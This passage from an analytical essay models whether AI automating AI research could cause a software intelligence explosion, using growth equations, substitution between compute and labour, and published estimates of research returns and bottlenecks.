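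The comparison with people in 1517 supports Chollet's view more than Yudkowsky's. They had practically the same brains as we do, so the difference comes from what civilisation has accumulated since. Chimpanzees are a better example for Yudkowsky, because they live alongside our libraries and can't use them.

Chollet's claim about linear progress is harder to answer. Science is already a loop, since discoveries give scientists better instruments and methods, and it hasn't led to explosive growth. But a discovery in physics increases the number of physicists only slowly, because they have to be trained and funded. If a software improvement halves the computing power needed to run an AI researcher, a laboratory can run twice as many on the same chips the next day. This loop is faster than the one in science, but not necessarily fast enough to make progress faster than linear.

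Yudkowsky also points out that recursion is only one possible source of rapid gains, since Go programs had recently improved very quickly without anything he would call seed AI.

### A model of growth

Let $A$ be the quality of AI software, measured by how much it achieves with a given amount of computing power. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, doubling $A$ also doubles the number of AI researchers. A simple version of the models that economists use is then

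$$\frac{\dot{A}}{A} = k\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

where $\dot{A}/A$ is the growth rate of software quality. The exponent $\lambda$ is the return to research effort: twice as many researchers make progress $2^\lambda$ times as fast. With $\lambda = 1$ they never duplicate each other's work. The exponent $\beta$ measures how fast ideas get harder to find. After each doubling of software quality, a further 1 percent gain takes $2^\beta$ times as much progress of that kind. The constant $k$ covers everything else, including how well the researchers choose what to try.

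Each doubling takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months and $\lambda = 1$.

| Doubling | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| Third | 6 months | 12 months | 48 months |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 12 months | 96 months |
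| First ten together | 40 months | 10 years | 1,023 years |

With $\beta = 0.5$, the total time converges to $12/(1-2^{-0.5})$, or about 41 months, as the number of doublings grows. In the model, software quality is then infinite after 41 months. No real system can do that, so the model must break down before then. With $\beta = 2$, the growth rate falls in proportion to $A$, so software improves by the same absolute amount every month, which is the linear progress Chollet expects. In this model, he and Good disagree about whether $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$.

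The level of $A$ doesn't affect which of the two is larger, so no level of intelligence triggers the acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes this point with a reproduction number, like the one epidemiologists use. An epidemic grows when each patient infects more than one other person, however many are already ill. Similarly, AI progress amplifies itself when an improvement adds enough research productivity to outweigh the rising difficulty of the next one.

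### What a better exploration strategy changes

Suppose a laboratory discovers an exploration strategy that makes its research twice as productive. This doubles $k$ but doesn't change the exponent $\beta$. With $\beta = 2$, the first three doublings of software quality now take 6, 12 and 24 months, so quality grows eightfold in 42 months instead of 84. That would be a huge commercial advantage, but each doubling still takes twice as long as the last. With $\beta = 0.5$, the first three doublings take 6, 4.2 and 3 months, and the total time for all doublings converges to about 20 months, but growth was already accelerating before the discovery.

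A series of such discoveries can change the exponent if better software keeps producing them. If $k$ grows in proportion to $A^q$, the growth rate becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta+q}$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, the laboratory would have to double $k$ with every doubling of software quality to keep the doubling time at 12 months, and more than double it to accelerate. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Houlden, similarly treats the initial speed-up from automating research and the returns to further research as separate quantities.

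One successful self-improvement is therefore weak evidence of an explosion. Improvement@k measures a single step from an old improver to a new one, and the ignition test, which checked for a second step, was inconclusive. A laboratory that doubles its pace with AI assistants may also have had a one-time rise in $k$.

### Whether ideas get harder to find faster than research grows

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues studied industries from agriculture to semiconductors. According to Cunningham and colleagues' summary of the evidence, steady progress in such industries needs ever more research effort. In the model, this means $\beta$ is greater than zero.

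This finding doesn't rule out an explosion, although people sometimes cite it as proof that one can't happen. If the number of researchers stays fixed, any $\beta$ above zero makes growth slow down, but if better software supplies more researchers, growth still accelerates as long as $\beta$ is below $\lambda$. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson could therefore argue in 2025 that automating AI research might cause a software explosion, even though their estimates imply that ideas in software get harder to find.

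The useful quantity is the ratio $\lambda/\beta$, the return to research. Above 1, a doubling of research effort eventually yields more than one doubling of software quality. Researchers can estimate it from two growth rates. If software quality grows at a steady rate $g_A$ while research effort grows at $g_R$, the extra effort must exactly offset the extra difficulty, so $\lambda g_R = \beta g_A$ and

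$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_R}.$$

Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms improve threefold each year, meaning that the computing power needed for a given result falls by two-thirds. Based on staff numbers and chips, they estimate that research effort also grows about threefold each year. The ratio of the two growth rates is then $\ln 3/\ln 3 = 1$, the threshold between speeding up and slowing down. The true value is unlikely to be exactly 1, and neither estimate is precise enough to show whether it is above or below.

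Other evidence is no firmer. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, report that a 2024 survey of methods by Ege Erdil and colleagues found that returns above 1 are possible, with mixed results across fields. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill describe the evidence for increasing returns as suggestive but very uncertain, and argue that existing claims rest on weak data and misspecified models.

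The NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, gives some evidence of how much work improvements take. By the time METR studied it, 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans* reports METR's rough estimate that each 1 percent speedup took 16 hours of human work, most of it on ideas that failed. At that rate, the 33-fold speedup would have taken about 5,600 hours, or nearly three working years. A single average isn't enough to estimate $\beta$, however. METR would have to compare the hours that went into early and late improvements, which would be hard because people remember failed attempts poorly.

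### Can researchers replace computing power?

The model so far assumes that more researchers are all that research needs. In practice, AI researchers also have to test their ideas, and tests use chips. Whitfill and Wu describe research effort with a formula that economists use for combining two inputs:

$$F = \left(\gamma K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + (1-\gamma)L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

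Here $K$ is the computing power available for research, $L$ is research labour from people or AI, and $\gamma$ is the weight on computing. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If $\sigma$ is high, better thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power, for example by picking experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. If $\sigma$ is close to zero, every idea needs its own large experiment, and extra researchers have to wait for computing power.

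The essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading laboratory's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, roughly a hundredfold increase. The next table shows how this would affect research effort if workforce and computing power had equal weight and computing power stayed the same.

| $\sigma$ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour |
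|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times | 3,200 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2.00 times |
| 0 | no change | no change |

When $\sigma$ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling that more labour cannot raise, so the condition for an explosion depends on $\sigma$. When $\sigma$ is above 1, $\lambda$ only has to exceed $\beta$, as before. At exactly 1, $(1-\gamma)\lambda$ has to exceed $\beta$, so with equal weights the example that doubled in 12, 8.5 and 6 months would double every 12 months instead. Below 1, $\beta$ has to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible, because a fixed group of human researchers could then cause an explosion without help from AI.

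The estimate of $\sigma$ is based on how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded between 2014 and 2024 as computing got cheaper relative to staff. When staff became 1 percent more expensive relative to computing, the ratio of computing to staff rose by about 2.6 percent ($\sigma$ = 2.58). On this estimate, computing and staff can easily replace each other, and an explosion is at least possible.

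But the largest models grew over the same period, and so did the experiments needed to improve them. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version in which the input was the number of experiments close in size to its largest training runs that a company could afford. These experiments became more expensive relative to staff, even though each unit of computing got cheaper. They estimated $\sigma$ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value at which extra labour achieves nothing by itself.

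The two versions support opposite conclusions, and both use only 27 observations. The weakest part of the data is research computing, which Whitfill and Wu had to assume was always one-third of training computing, a ratio they took from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for the same company and year, in which experiments made up 90 percent of research computing and final training runs 10 percent. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't bias $\sigma$ if the true ratio stayed constant, but it would if the true ratio changed. A changing ratio could especially distort the second version, where assuming a constant ratio amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

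The first estimate is also sensitive to how the price of computing is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the critical value of 1. In the model, this lower value implies that computing power eventually caps progress, yet they describe all their checks as giving similar results.

The second version seems closer to how laboratories work, since a method that helps a small model doesn't always help a large one. Which version is right probably depends on the kind of research. Speeding up a piece of code needs only short tests, whereas a new model design may have to be tested at full size. A laboratory could get better evidence by giving its teams random amounts of labour and computing and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest this experiment and a much cheaper alternative, which is to ask managers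 how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

Human labour can be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) divides research into many necessary tasks, some of which only people can do. More efficient AI finishes the automated tasks faster, while more capable AI reduces the share left to people. As with the choice of research directions, the human share limits how fast research can go, and only more capable AI can raise that limit. The paper deliberately leaves out the computing needed for experiments and training, so its conditions for an explosion are optimistic on that point.

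### How strong the loop is now

Discussions of recursive self-improvement often mix up several claims. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note by two members of Cunningham's team, observes that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to AI research, others for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and others for full automation. The paper uses "self-sustaining acceleration" instead, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up even without additional staff or chips.

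Cunningham and colleagues write the condition as a product of three numbers that has to exceed 1:

$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The first is the return to research, which they put at 1. The last, $\varepsilon_{C,A}$, is how much capabilities rise as algorithms get more efficient. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and estimate $\varepsilon_{C,A}$ to be 6.5. At that value, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index.

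The middle number, $\varepsilon_{R,C}$, is how much research effort rises with each extra point, and it is the hardest to measure. To close the loop, the 4.5 points have to double research effort, which takes an increase of around 15 percent per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so on this calculation Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to Opus 4.8 made its research 15 percent more productive.

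The available evidence suggests a smaller gain. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. With Redwood Research's lower estimate of 1.55 times, the gain is under 3 percent per point.

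At 9 percent, the product of the three numbers is about 0.56, which is below the threshold, but the loop still amplifies progress. An initial improvement leads to a second one 0.56 times its size, then a third 0.32 times its size, and the total approaches about 2.3 times the initial improvement. AI can therefore make research a good deal faster without making it accelerate on its own.

The conclusion depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress, and published estimates of that rate vary widely. The following table changes only that rate.

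| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
| 6 times | 1.63 | 9% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

All four rates come from published estimates. A 9 percent gain is about enough at sixfold progress and more than enough at tenfold. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. If overall research effort is also growing faster, the return to research is lower and the required gain is higher.

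The 9 percent figure is also an average over more than a year. If the first eight points brought no benefit and the last eight brought the whole fourfold gain, the recent gain per point would be 19 percent, above the paper's threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, because AI that can complete whole tasks helps research far more than AI that suggests the next line of code. Their conclusion that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining is reasonable, but I wouldn't rely on it for long.

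### Why an acceleration might stop

Even a loop above the threshold can drop back below it. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training much more than others, which would produce growth spurts. Suppose training has two stages that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that stage ten times as efficient reduces total compute from 100 units to 55, and making it infinitely efficient reduces the total to 50. The spurt ends at a twofold gain unless AI starts to improve the other stage. The same kind of limit applied to AlphaEvolve's faster kernel in Gemini's training.

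Better algorithms may also be useful only with bigger training runs. There is evidence that much algorithmic progress has helped large models more than small ones. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version in which capabilities equal $\min(A,T) \times T$, where $A$ is the level of the algorithms and $T$ is training compute. With $T$ at 100, raising $A$ from 50 to 100 doubles capabilities from 5,000 to 10,000, but raising it further does nothing until the laboratory buys more chips. Progress may have favored large models partly because laboratories had little reason to search for algorithms that work well on a fixed amount of compute while their supply of chips kept growing.

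Growing revenue from AI could ease a chip shortage by paying for more chips. That loop is slower than the software loop because it requires building data centres. Local opposition contributed to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

Data could also limit capability growth. Some researchers believe that most of what looks like algorithmic progress comes from better training data. AI can help filter text or build training environments, but filtering is probably a one-time gain.

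*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes a newer version of Chollet's point about the environment. It argues that automating AI research won't quickly lead to superintelligence in every field, because a system gets good at solving problems only by encountering them. An AI laboratory has plenty of coding problems, but many other problems, such as treating patients or handling lawsuits, arise only outside it.

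Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind, so AI could get better at coding and mathematics at an accelerating rate while progress in messier work continued at an ordinary pace. A narrow system might still discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in every field.

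### The current disagreement

Whitfill and Wu quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as writing in 2025 that AI's help in building smarter AI could turn a temporary lead into "a durable advantage". In the growth model, whether this happens depends on the exponent $\beta$. If two laboratories follow the same path six months apart and $\beta = 0.5$, the leader's software starts out about 1.4 times as good and is 4.9 times as good after 30 months. With $\beta = 1$, the ratio stays at 1.4. With $\beta = 2$, it shrinks from 1.5 to 1.1, so the advantage gradually fades.

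In May 2026, his co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60 percent chance that an AI system would be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. This is a forecast of automation, which doesn't by itself imply acceleration. A fully automated laboratory with $\beta$ above $\lambda$ would still slow down if it got no additional chips. In August 2025, METR published forecasts of something closer to acceleration, a tripling by 2029 in the growth rate of effective compute (the amount of computing combined with the efficiency of the algorithms). Experts gave it a median chance of 20 percent, and forecasters with strong track records gave it 8 percent. Those forecasts are more than a year old, and most of the evidence about how much AI helps research has appeared since.

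*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, concludes that continued acceleration "cannot be ruled out". It estimates that each year hardware performance per dollar grows by a factor of 1.5, spending by 2.5, and algorithmic efficiency by 3. Together these multiply effective compute by about 11 each year, which the report rounds down to ten.

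By these figures, more than half of today's progress comes from outside the software loop. At 6.5 index points for each unit of $\ln(\text{effective compute})$, algorithms add about 7 points a year, while hardware and spending together add almost 9. If AI made algorithmic progress twice as fast, the total would rise from about 16 points a year to 23, an increase of less than half. If growth in spending stopped at the same time, nearly all of that increase would disappear.

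Sceptics mostly doubt that fast growth can last. A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, rejects the idea of literally infinite growth and adds that exponential growth alone isn't an explosion, since savings at 1 percent interest also grow exponentially. Genewein and colleagues agree that growth in finite systems normally levels off into an S-shaped curve, and they cite the philosopher David Thorstad for the view that sustained hyperbolic growth, the kind in the $\beta = 0.5$ example, is a strong assumption. But they say nobody knows when frictions will slow growth. The METR note considers bottlenecks in data, computing and experiments but doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so it doesn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

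How much an acceleration would matter depends on how far software can improve. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a limit of eight times today's quality, software reaches that limit in about 26 months instead of the 36 it would take at a steady pace, a difference most people outside the laboratories would hardly notice. With a limit of 1,000 times today's quality, it takes about 40 months instead of ten years, and more than 90 percent of the improvement comes in the last nine months.
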